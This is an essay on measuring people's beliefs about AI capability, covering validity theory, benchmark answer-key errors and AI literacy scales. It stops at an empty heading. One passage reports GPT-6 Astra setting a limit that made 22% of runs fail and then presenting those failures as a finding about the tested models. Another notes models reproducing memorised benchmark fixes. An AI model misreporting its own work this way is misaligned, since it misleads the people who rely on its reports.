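# Measuring How Accurately People Understand What AI Can and Cannot Do

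## What does it mean to understand AI accurately?

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill a non-specialist needs to understand, use and judge artificial intelligence. The field is young. Most of the research on teaching AI to people without technical training was less than a year old when *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) set out the definition that later reviews start from.

AI literacy includes accurate beliefs about capability, meaning what a given AI system can do, how often it succeeds, and with what tools and effort. People use these beliefs to decide whether to hand a task to a chatbot, whether to check its answer, or which rules to write for the companies that sell it. Long and Magerko warned that common misconceptions could lead to misdirected regulation and public disappointment. It would therefore be useful to measure how accurate these beliefs are.

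Definitions of AI literacy help less with this question than one might expect. Long and Magerko define it as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and work with it, and use it as a tool at home and at work. They drew on 150 documents, from textbooks to opinion polls, and sorted 17 competencies under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it, and how people perceive it. A year later, Ng, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualizing AI literacy*, reviewed 30 articles and identified four aspects: knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating it and creating with it, and ethical issues.

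Both frameworks describe what somebody might teach about AI, and only a small part of each covers capability. Only the fifth of the 17 competencies is directly about which problems AI handles well and badly, so a test that weighted all 17 equally would give it about 6% of the marks. Material on capability also goes out of date fastest. In 2020 Long and Magerko could write that humans remained better at most tasks requiring creativity, emotion, knowledge transfer and social interaction. The competency still makes sense in 2026, but anyone who memorised that list has mainly learned what AI could and couldn't do in 2020.

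### One official and one chatbot

Take an official in a licensing department who uses a chatbot to summarise long applications. A researcher could measure at least five things about her:

- her knowledge of how the chatbot works, for instance that it learned from large amounts of text;
- her beliefs about what it can do, for instance that it copies figures correctly 19 times in 20;
- her skill in using it, which shows in the summaries she sends out;
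- her trust in it;
- her confidence in her own knowledge of all this.

Her belief about the figures is either true or false of this particular chatbot, and someone could check it by counting. To judge whether her trust is warranted, they would have to compare it with the chatbot's actual record.

A person can have one of these without having the rest. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of measures for competent AI use, gives hypothetical examples, such as a person who knows a great deal about AI but relies on it poorly, and another who has little technical knowledge but diligently checks every claim. Several studies have found similar gaps empirically.

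Capability beliefs and trust came apart in an experiment by Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*. They showed 270 American Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three. People who saw three functions rated the assistant as more versatile, but the display had no reliable effect on any of the three kinds of trust that the researchers measured. (Versatility is a thin sort of capability belief, since it leaves out how often each function works.)

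A person's eagerness to use AI is not reliable evidence that they overestimate what it can do. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in cross-country data and six further studies that people with lower AI literacy were typically more open to AI. Differences in how capable people thought AI was did not account for this link, but a sense of AI as magical did.

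As for confidence, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that when pupils in a school study worked on a science task with a language model, their ratings of themselves predicted neither how they managed their use of the model nor how well they did.

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output, whatever one believes about it. It needs its own term because people do not predict even their own behaviour very well. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that participants said they would use AI for 33% of tasks, while the actual rate was 47%. On easy versions of the tasks, the predicted rate was 20% and the actual rate was 38%, and the study found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort.

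### Two ways of being right about a chatbot

Even if the researcher cares only about the official's beliefs, "accurate" has two meanings. Suppose the chatbot summarises 100 applications and gets 80 right. The official, asked about each summary before anyone checks it, gives every one an 80% chance of being right. Her calibration is perfect, because her stated probabilities match how often the summaries are right, but she has no idea which 20 are wrong. A colleague gives 99% to every summary that turns out right and 95% to every one that turns out wrong. His discrimination is perfect, because he always gives the right summaries a higher probability than the wrong ones, but he would still send out most of the wrong ones because 95% sounds safe.

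Whether calibration or discrimination matters more depends on the task. Calibration alone can help a good deal in deciding whether the department should buy the chatbot, but deciding which summaries to reread requires discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models that estimate the reliability of their own answers. In its example, discrimination is weak enough that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) applies both ideas to people's confidence in a model's answers, and reports that both improved when the wording of the model's explanations was matched to the model's own confidence. Formulas exist for scoring each kind of accuracy.

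### Three ways of collecting evidence

The cheapest instrument is the self-report scale, a questionnaire on which people rate their own knowledge or skill. In a typical item from an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), respondents rated on a five-point scale whether they could distinguish AI-written from human-written text. Such ratings record respondents' opinions of their own skill, so researchers would have to test them on actual texts to observe the skill itself.

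Researchers measure trust in much the same way. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) used a single question, "How much do you trust the information or advice from AI chatbots?", separately from a ten-item self-rating of ChatGPT literacy. Separating the two was sensible, because participants' average literacy ratings were above 4 on five-point scales, while their average trust was around 3.

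A knowledge test consists of questions with right and wrong answers. For example, if a chatbot with no web access gives a complete reference to a journal article, must the article exist? The correct answer is no, because a language model can hallucinate, meaning it can produce false statements in fluent prose. The question specifies "no web access" because a chatbot that can look up the article is a different system with a different error rate.

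In a performance task, people do a piece of work with or about an AI system, and somebody marks the work. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe one in which the candidate checks a draft written by an AI assistant. The testers' software has inserted errors into the draft, such as a claim that the source document does not support. To reach the passing standard the candidate has to correct the errors and also leave the true statements alone, including the surprising ones, because otherwise a person who distrusted everything would do very well. (The team works for an institute that is developing the test commercially.)

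Peh and colleagues point out that people can know about hallucinations and still fail to catch one in their own work under time pressure. A performance task comes closer to measuring whether they would catch it, but it takes more marking and fits fewer questions into an hour. It can also miss what people believe. The official might catch every planted error because she checks everything line by line, and still be quite wrong about how often the chatbot makes mistakes.

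### Reliability and validity

Reliability is one of two properties on which testers judge these instruments. It is how far a score would stay the same if somebody repeated the measurement. The classical theory treats each observed score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. It runs from 0, when all the variation is random error, to 1, when none of it is. Longer tests are more reliable because random errors partly cancel. If a test has reliability ρ and testers make it k times as long with similar questions, the new reliability is kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). For example, doubling a ten-question test with a reliability of 0.6 raises its reliability to 0.75.

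Validity is how far the evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score. The official might rate her AI skills at 4.2 out of 5 in March and again in June. Her ratings would be highly reliable, but she could be wrong about her skills both times. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) argues that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself, so "a valid test of AI literacy" is shorthand at best. A questionnaire score may support the claim that she feels confident without supporting the claim that she is competent.

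The simple way to check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure is to compare it with an accepted standard, as when an employer checks whether test scores predict later performance. Understanding of AI has no standard that everyone accepts. Psychologists faced the same problem with attributes such as anxiety, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the answer that testers still start from. It uses "construct" to mean an attribute that the tester assumes people have and that test performance is assumed to reflect. The tester states what else should be true if the assumption is right, then checks whether it is true.

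Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and the two interpretations lead to different predictions. If it measures ambition, a threat to the students' money should give different results, and scores should correlate with vocational aims. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of such expected relations a nomological network. The more of these relations researchers confirm, the stronger the case for the interpretation, though they can never finally prove it.

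The network for a test of whether people understand what AI can do might include three relationships. High scorers should be better at forecasting which tasks a chatbot will complete. Scores should rise after people watch the chatbot succeed and fail at similar tasks. Scores should also be only weakly related to how much people like AI, and if they correlate mainly with liking, the test measures liking rather than understanding.

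Two of Cronbach and Meehl's warnings apply here. First, agreement among a test's questions is weak evidence of validity, and very high agreement can lower validity. Ten paraphrases of "I am good with AI," for example, would get very similar answers. Second, people who define a construct differently can reasonably reach opposite verdicts on a test from the same evidence. Definitions of AI literacy range from ethics to programming, so this is bound to happen unless testers specify which part they mean.

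Messick divided the ways a score can go wrong into two kinds. In construct under-representation, the test leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure. A quiz about neural networks and training data, for example, leaves out what the resulting systems can do. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores depend on something besides the construct. Hard vocabulary can lower the score of a poor reader who knows the subject well, and stray clues or familiar material can raise the score of someone who doesn't. Peh and colleagues add a new and powerful case of construct-irrelevant variance, the candidate who pastes the question into an AI assistant and hands in the reply. Messick thought that both threats were present in every assessment and that what counts as irrelevant was often contentious. One contentious question here is whether an official's knowledge of licensing law should count in a test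 of whether she can tell a good AI summary from a bad one.

### From a test answer to "this official understands what AI can do"

Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, turned validation into a chain of inferences, each with assumptions that need evidence. In Peh and colleagues' summary, the chain runs from the observed performance to a score, then to performance on similar tasks, then to performance in real life, and finally to a decision.

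Suppose the official takes a 40-question test. Each question describes a task, and she estimates how likely the office chatbot is to complete it. She does well, and her manager writes in her file that she understands what AI can do.

The step from her answers to a score assumes that the answers are her own and are marked correctly. Correct marking requires clear questions, and somebody must have run the chatbot on those tasks often enough to know its success rate. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on these methods, lists empirical checks of question wording, response options and scoring as evidence for this step.

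Generalizing from the score to similar tasks assumes that the 40 questions are a fair sample of those tasks. If 35 of them concern summaries, the score mainly supports a claim about summaries. Research on performance testing has long shown that people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they get, so testers need many tasks for a dependable score. "AI" in the manager's sentence also covers far more than one chatbot. Nothing in the test concerns image generators or the model that will replace this chatbot next spring.

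The next step is to infer from her test score how she works at her desk, where nobody asks her for a probability and a queue of applicants is waiting. To check this inference, we could compare her score with what she does with real summaries, including which ones she checks and which she passes on. Deciding what to do with the score is a further step. A mistake does little harm if the manager uses the score to excuse her from a training course. But if he uses it to put her in charge of the department's AI purchases, he needs a defensible pass mark and some reason to think that people who score above it make better purchases.

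If any one step fails, the sentence in her file goes beyond the evidence. Few testers can support every step. Peh and colleagues are open about which steps they can support. As of November 2026, they had evidence for the scoring and for where they set the pass mark, all of it from simulated candidates, and they had not yet compared results with supervisors' judgements of real work.

### Who uses the scores

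Messick noted that general evidence about what a test score means may not show that the test is relevant and useful for a particular purpose. Cizek goes further in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, arguing that testers have slowed progress in their field by using the word "validity" for two incompatible concerns, the meaning of a score and the justification for using it. On either view, good evidence for one use of a test does not carry over to another.

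A teacher mostly wants to know whether a lesson worked, so they need a measure that changes when pupils learn. In the school study, a workshop improved how pupils managed their use of the language model, but their self-ratings hardly changed. A teacher who had relied on the self-rating questionnaire would have concluded that the workshop failed.

An employer makes decisions about individuals, sometimes from a single test, so it needs highly reliable scores and evidence that they correlate with job performance. Governments and international bodies are more interested in whole populations. UNESCO has published a competency framework for students, the OECD and the European Commission have published one for AI literacy, and the OECD plans to assess media and AI literacy in 2029 as part of PISA, its international study of school pupils. Random errors in individual scores largely cancel out in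 averages over thousands of pupils, but questions that are harder in one language than in another bias comparisons between language groups. Messick regarded whether scores keep the same meaning across groups as a continuing empirical question.

Researchers who study how knowledge relates to trust or use can also tolerate noisy individual scores. But if something else, such as a general fondness for technology, raises both the "knowledge" score and the trust score, the two will correlate even when knowledge has no effect on trust.

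## How do we know the right answer about what an AI can do?

We can't score the official's estimates of how likely her office chatbot was to complete each of 40 tasks without an answer key, a record of which answers count as correct and on what evidence. A geography teacher can take the key from an atlas, but for the chatbot somebody has to run the tasks and decide which results are good enough, and two careful people can disagree.

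### One claim about programming

A tester could mark the claim "AI can do a day's programming work" true or false using results for a single model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) lists Anthropic's own figures on three programming tests. Clauday's *Endor Labs Tested Fable 5 on Real Security Work* reports that the security company Endor Labs had the model fix 200 real security holes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* adds a result on freelance projects, which include web apps but also a lot of design and architecture.

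| What Fable 5 had to do | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fix reported bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | The fix passes automatic tests | 95.5% |
| Fix harder bugs (SWE-bench Pro) | The fix passes automatic tests | 80.3% |
| Fix security holes (Endor Labs) | The program still works | 59.8% |
| Write changes to software (FrontierCode Diamond) | The change meets the test's quality standard | 29.3% |
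| Fix security holes (Endor Labs) | The fix passes the security check | 19.0% |
| Complete freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | Human judges find the work at least as good as a paid professional's | 15.8% |

Harder tasks explain some of this spread. But both Endor Labs figures cover the same 200 tasks, and the score drops from 60% to 19% when the tester checks security as well as function. Scores also depend on the model version. On the freelance projects, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index first came out, and a slightly older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, scored 8.3%.

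None of these tests directly measures a day's work. The research group METR comes closer, because it grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person and reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's 2025 paper, models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks about a fifth as long. If that ratio still held, a model that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would reach 80% only on tasks of about an hour and a half. Two people could agree on all of these numbers and still disagree about whether the model can do a day's programming work.

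The number of attempts has a similar effect. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and every time with probability p^k. With p = 0.5 and five attempts, these are 97% and 3%. A model that misreads a task once will often misread it again, so real attempts are not independent and the 97% is too high. One success among five attempts is also useful only if somebody can tell which attempt worked.

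Time and money also limit what a test can show. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach its top score on one index of benchmarks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at roughly 40 minutes a task, while an earlier model scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. A one-hour limit per task could widen that gap a good deal. In a comparison by the data company Snorkel AI, many of Fable 5.1's failures were time-outs, usually with the work close to right, and a longer limit might have turned some of them into successes.

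The right answer also depends on what "AI" includes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) argues for testing the whole system, including its instructions and tools, because that is what people use. It accepts that the same model will then get different scores in different software. Adding tools can also lower a score. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents 50 physics problems with and without web search. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with search and 46 without. GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, solved 21 with search and 26 without, largely because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems.

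Finally, a programmer who reads a model's first draft and asks for corrections will get better results than one who makes a single request. Chandra and colleagues expect that such feedback would substantially improve even their weakest agents, though they did not test this.

### When the experts' key was wrong

Even if the tester has settled all of that, the answer key can still contain mistakes, and people who can check it become harder to find as models improve.

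The 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval* came from specialists who had worked out the answers but not published them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less to solve. At first, Astra seemed to have failed several more problems than it had. When the team consulted them again, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in each case. Two other questions did not fully specify their conventions, so the team accepted more than one answer. The only problem Astra still failed with web search involves some play on the question's wording, and no other agent solved it.

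This is good evidence that an expert's answer can be worse than the model's. But checking the answer key only where a strong model disagrees with it misses any error that the expert and the model share. The team also ran each agent only once. If we treat the problems as a random sample, Astra's 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, all of which Astra also solved, so the two disagreed on three problems. If the agents were equally good, three disagreements would all favor the same agent one time in four, so we could not be confident in the answer to a test question about which is better at physics calculations.

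Errors in an answer key can last a long time, as they did in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems and other experts reviewed them. A second review of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, according to Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original set, about eight times the error rate found in the subsample.

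If a third of the answers in an answer key are wrong, even a flawless solver scores no more than about 67%. Such errors make models look weaker than they are, so a person with an accurate belief will appear to overestimate them. Memorised answers have the opposite effect. Endor Labs confirmed cheating in 38 of its 200 tasks, nearly always by a model reproducing fixes from its training data. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind the 95.5% in the table, had both problems. OpenAI said in February 2026 that some of the benchmark's tasks had been in models' training data, and that many of the automatic tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

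### What a benchmark score stands for

Even if a benchmark's answer key is correct, an AI's score doesn't establish whether it can do the tasks people have beliefs about. An official who uses a chatbot wonders whether it can do her work, not how well it does on a benchmark. AI benchmarks therefore raise the same validity problems that testers know from human exams.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed how well the benchmarks in 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences measure what they are supposed to. It warns that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and the ability being measured can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and policy, and it offers benchmark makers a checklist. Epoch AI has begun to grade individual benchmarks. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced eight of these reviews in *The Epoch Brief*. One benchmark was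 verified, three were found to be flawed, and four did not supply enough information for a verdict. Eight is too few to generalise from, but a tester who took an answer key from one of them at random would probably have picked a benchmark that was not verified.

Epoch AI's staff compared benchmark scores directly with performance on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's employees do and graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. On the real tasks, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. The two models are therefore about equally capable according to the index, but not according to the graded work.

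*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% in an earlier round of the study means the output met 65% of the items on a grading list, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An answer key that gave partial credit would put the AI's success at about two-thirds, while one that counted only usable work would put it at zero.

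That zero partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates it. A test that drops each task once a model can do it will always show models failing. The October round also had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation, so the 17-point gap in the later round may not hold for other kinds of work. For example, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from eleven fields but still called it bad at software engineering.

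### Asking people instead of running the model

Running a model many times on every task is expensive, so a tester might prefer to ask knowledgeable people what it can do. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) gives some idea of how noisy an answer key made this way could be. Gan needed scores for 19,265 descriptions of work tasks from a US government database, and had four people rate 200 of them on a scale from 0 (the task consists of judging something) to 100 (the task consists of producing it). One might expect this to be easier than rating what AI can do, since the answer is in the description.

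Two raters differed by 23.8 points on average. One rater's scores averaged 55.5 and another's 74.3, so they also used the scale differently. The reliability of a single rater was 0.48. The formula that predicts the reliability of a longer test also works for adding raters. For four raters it gives 4 × 0.482 / (1 + 3 × 0.482) = 0.79, which is the figure Gan reports for their average. But averaging only removes differences between raters, so if all four have last year's models in mind, their average will be out of date even though it is more reliable.

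In June 2026, Gan used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score whether a current model "with typical tool access" could do each task to a professional standard. The scores correlate at 0.80 with an older measure of which office tasks are exposed to AI, and at 0.48 with how much people in each occupation use AI. Neither of those measures records whether a model succeeded at the tasks. The scores may be good enough for comparing occupations, as Gan intended, but they would be a poor standard for judging whether an individual's beliefs are accurate.

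### Settled, dated and contested questions

Some questions about AI have settled answers. For example, chatbots can hallucinate and can give two different answers to the same question because of how they produce text. Other answers are settled because an event has already happened. AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, and Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem among them, so the answer to "Has an AI ever solved a famous open problem?" will always be yes. A claim that AI has never done something can become false later.

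However, a single event is weak evidence of a success rate. Many people have used AI to try to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI points out that outsiders often don't know how many people tried, on which problems, with which models or at what cost. The solutions prove that a model can succeed, but nobody can work out how often it does without knowing how many attempts failed.

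Most of what the official needs to know falls under the dated questions, whose answers hold only for a particular model, setting and time. Two examples are "How often does this chatbot copy figures correctly?" and "How often does GPT-6 Astra, with web search, solve a specialist's physics problem?" The answers go out of date, sometimes within months, and a tester then has to pay to establish new ones.

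People can agree on everything a model does and still disagree on a contested question, such as whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) takes AGI to mean an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is almost there. Burnell and colleagues would instead compare a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, across ten mental faculties such as attention and social cognition. The same system could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

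The right answer is even harder to establish for whether AI "understands." In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, so about half of them would be wrong under any answer key. Burnell and colleagues avoid this question by measuring what a system accomplishes rather than how.

### A lesson from the evolution question

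American surveys of scientific knowledge have long included the true-or-false item "Human beings, as we know them today, developed from earlier species of animals." Biologists regard the answer as settled, but people's responses depend on the wording. In 2012 the General Social Survey gave some respondents the usual version and others one that began "according to the theory of evolution." Only 48% answered the usual version correctly, compared with 72% for the other. About a quarter of Americans apparently knew what the theory states but would not endorse it.

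The National Science Board, which oversees the official report on these surveys, had already left the item out of its 2010 edition, saying that it mixed knowledge with belief. Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how people reason about science, later found that among less religious people, those who knew more science were much more likely to get the item right. Among more religious people, knowing more science made little difference, so for them the item mostly measured religious identity.

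The item "AI understands what you write" would carry the same risk, and it has no agreed answer. Items with a well-established answer could also develop this problem. For example, if illustrators, out of loyalty to their profession, began to deny that AI can produce professional illustrations, their answers would no longer show what they know.

Adding "according to" is an easy fix, but it changes what the item measures. The tester wanted to measure what the official believes. She may know that, according to the IT department, the chatbot gets 19 figures in 20 right, but if she doesn't believe it, she will go on checking every figure.

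### Rules for a defensible item

1. Name the model, its version, its tools and the date. "AI" is not specific enough to have a success rate.
2. Define success so that two markers would agree on it, and say who judges. "Works" and "works and is secure" are different questions.
3. State the limits on time, cost, attempts and human help. Epoch AI does this for FrontierMath by printing the full prompt, with a limit of one million tokens (short pieces of text) per problem and 30 seconds for each program the model runs.
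4. Ask how often, and avoid "can". If the question is whether a model succeeds more than half the time, drop any task where the evidence is close. For example, 27 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 40% to 67%.
5. Have someone check the key independently, including the answers on which the experts and the model agree. Check too whether the model could have memorised the solutions.
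6. Include tasks that the model does well and tasks that it does badly, so that nobody can score highly by always answering yes or always answering no.
7. Leave out contested words, or put them in a separate set of questions about opinions. Then test each item to see whether people who know more do better on it in every group.
8. Keep a dated record of the key and of every change to it. *PHYRD* (2026), a physics benchmark that grows as new research comes out, calls for this at each update, along with a fresh check of the reference solutions and the scoring.

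Under these rules, "AI can do a day's programming work" might become: "In November 2026 a company gave Claude Fable 5.2 one attempt at each of 100 changes to the company's software. Each change would take one of the company's programmers about eight hours. The model could run the company's tests but had no web access or human help, and could spend up to $50 per change. How many of the changes did the company accept without edits?" That is a lot to read for one mark, and it puts slow readers at a disadvantage. A tester can reduce the problem by describing the setting once and asking about ten kinds of change.

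## How good are the existing AI literacy questionnaires and tests?

Most published measures of AI literacy ask people to rate themselves. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) looked for every scale whose developers had published the questions and reported how they checked them. It found 16 scales, covered by 22 studies, as of June 2024. Thirteen were self-report scales and three were knowledge tests. The oldest dated from 2021.

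Lintner graded the scales with COSMIN, a checklist from medicine for judging health questionnaires. COSMIN assesses each property of a scale separately. For each property, the reviewer rates every study's methods from "very good" to "inadequate" according to their weakest point. The reviewer then compares each study's result with a fixed threshold and combines the studies into one grade per scale. Many of Lintner's grades were question marks, meaning there was no usable evidence either way.

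This table counts the scales with at least some positive evidence in Lintner's ratings.

| Property | What the reviewer wants to know | Scales (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Structural validity | Do the answers group together as the developers expected? | 15 |
| Internal consistency | Do answers to questions in the same group go together? | 15 |
| Content validity | Do experts and future test-takers find the questions relevant, complete and clear? | 8 |
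| Construct validity | Do scores relate to other measures, or differ between groups, as predicted? | 7 |
| Responsiveness | Do scores change when people learn? | 3 |
| Measurement invariance | Do the questions work the same way for, say, men and women? | 2 |
| Reliability | Do people get similar scores on another occasion? | 2 |
| Cross-cultural validity | Do the questions work the same way after translation? | 0 |
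| Measurement error | How large are the errors in one person's score? | 0 |

Developers can check structure and internal consistency with a single online survey. Repeat testing is more work, because the same people have to come back. The field had mostly done the cheap checks. (COSMIN also includes comparison with an accepted standard, which Lintner left out because AI literacy has none.)

COSMIN ranks content validity above everything else and sets a fairly modest requirement for it, which is that both experts and people like the future test-takers judge the questions. The developers of seven scales, including three of the best known, never consulted people like the future test-takers. Lintner found AILS the best-supported scale for the general public, but even its evidence on content was "very low". Lintner worked alone, so a second reviewer might have changed some of the middling grades,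 though probably not the zeros.

### The main scales and tests

In AILS, the AI Literacy Scale by Wang and colleagues, people rate on a seven-point scale how far they agree with 12 statements about awareness, use, evaluation and ethics. Carolus, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *MAILS -- Meta AI Literacy Scale*, criticised AILS for drawing heavily on older work about digital literacy. Their scale, MAILS, adds psychological skills such as managing one's emotions when dealing with AI. In the short form, which Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024) presented in *MAILS*, people rate from 0 to 10 their ability to assess "what advantages and disadvantages the use of an artificial intelligence entails". SNAIL, which Laupichler, Aster and colleagues (2023) presented in *Development of the "Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy"*, is based on several rounds of consulting experts.

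Most of the progress since Lintner's review has been in knowledge tests. Verí followed the field up to August 2026 and lists several new ones. GLAT, by Jin and colleagues, covers generative AI, which produces text or images. Klein-Avraham and colleagues wrote a test for adults that includes questions on how far to trust AI-generated information. To build AICOS, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, 2025) collected 282 questions from earlier tests and online courses, cut them to 107, tried those on 514 people and kept 51. A 12-question short form, AICOS-S, followed in 2026.

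Marie Hornberger and her colleagues in Munich wrote an older test in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Lintner graded that first version. Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues then revised 12 questions, translated the test into English and gave it to students in three countries for *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students* (2025).

| Instrument | Type | Questions | Main sample | Structure and internal consistency |
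|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS | Self-report | 12 | 325 adults | Four factors; alpha 0.83 and 0.88 in two later studies of nurses |
| SNAIL | Self-report | 31 | 415 adults without AI expertise | Three factors: technical understanding, critical appraisal, practical application; alphas meet COSMIN's threshold |
| MAILS | Self-report | 34 | 300 adults | Four modules usable separately; alpha 0.77 for the 10-question short form |
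| Hornberger's test, revised | Knowledge | 28 | 1,465 students in Germany, the UK and the US | One factor; alpha 0.74 |
| SAIL4ALL | Knowledge | 56 | 619 adults (true/false version) | Four subscales with no overall score; one of them performs poorly |
| GLAT | Knowledge | 20 | 355 students | Fits a two-parameter item response model; alpha 0.80 |
| AICOS | Knowledge | 51 | 514 German-speaking adults | One factor and six factors both fit; alpha 0.83 |
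| AICOS-S | Knowledge | 12 | 2,131 German-speaking adults | One factor; alpha 0.71 |
| Klein-Avraham and colleagues | Knowledge | 26 | 800 internet users in Israel | Three types of knowledge crossed with three domains |

Verí summarised the newer evidence without repeating the COSMIN grading, so the old and new instruments can't be compared by grade. Researchers have also published scales for related attributes, including trust in AI, dependence on it and critical thinking while using it.

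### Factor analysis

Suppose that people who get one question about AI ethics right tend to get a second one right as well. A simple explanation is that both answers depend on something the questions have in common, such as knowledge of AI ethics. Statisticians call this a factor. In the usual model, a person's answer to question j is

x_j = λ_j F + e_j

Here F is the person's level on the factor, and e_j covers everything that affects only this question. The loading λ_j shows how strongly the answer depends on the factor. If all the quantities are standardized, the correlation between two questions on the same factor should equal the product of their loadings. Two of the ethics questions in AICOS have loadings of 0.66 and 0.63, so the model predicts a correlation of 0.66 × 0.63 = 0.42.

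The analyst starts with the observed correlations between all pairs of questions (1,275 pairs for a 51-question test). Software then finds the loadings that most closely reproduce them, and the analyst checks how large the remaining differences are. In an exploratory analysis, which Laupichler and colleagues used for SNAIL, the analyst uses the data to help decide how many factors there are. In a confirmatory analysis, the developers specify beforehand which questions belong to which factor.

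Developers usually report the model's fit with a few summary numbers. RMSEA measures the size of the misfit, and values below 0.05 count as good. CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which no questions are related, and values above 0.95 count as very good.

AICOS easily passes with either one general factor (RMSEA 0.010, CFI 0.980) or six factors, one for each topic (RMSEA 0.009, CFI 0.985). The answers are therefore consistent with AI literacy being either one ability or six. A test can also fit well overall and still contain weak questions. One AICOS question on understanding AI has a loading of 0.11, so the factor accounts for about 1% (0.11²) of the variation in responses to it.

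Factor analysis doesn't settle what belongs in the definition of AI literacy either. In MAILS, the ability to create AI was a separate factor from AI literacy, but AILQ, a questionnaire for secondary schools based on the same framework, includes it as part of AI literacy.

### The two-parameter item response model

Factor analysis describes a set of questions as a whole. Item response theory gives the probability that a particular person answers a particular question correctly. In the two-parameter model this is

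P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The person's ability is θ, with 0 for an average person and 1 for someone one standard deviation above average. The question's difficulty is b, the ability at which people have a 50% chance of getting it right. Its discrimination is a, which determines how steeply the chance rises with ability. (Here discrimination is a property of a question, not of a person as before.)

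The AICOS question "What is a 'prompt'?" is easy (difficulty b = −1.45) and has a discrimination of a = 1.00. An average person answers it correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.45)), or 81%. The probability is 61% for someone one standard deviation below average and 92% for someone one standard deviation above. Another AICOS question on generative AI is about as easy (b = −1.29) but has a lower discrimination (a = 0.41), so the probabilities for the same two people are 53% and 72%. The question about prompts therefore better distinguishes people who know a lot from people who don't.

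With multiple-choice questions, people can also guess. A three-parameter model adds a floor c, so that the probability becomes c + (1 − c)P. Hornberger and colleagues set c at 0.25 because their questions have four options. Blind guessing would get a student about 7.5 of their original 30 questions right, and the average student got 15. (Markus and colleagues also used the three-parameter model, but estimated a floor of zero for both of the questions above, so the simpler formula works for them.)

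The model also shows that AICOS is most precise for people near the middle of the scale. It is less precise for people who know very little or a great deal about AI, so it would be a poor way to choose between two strong candidates.

### Cronbach's alpha

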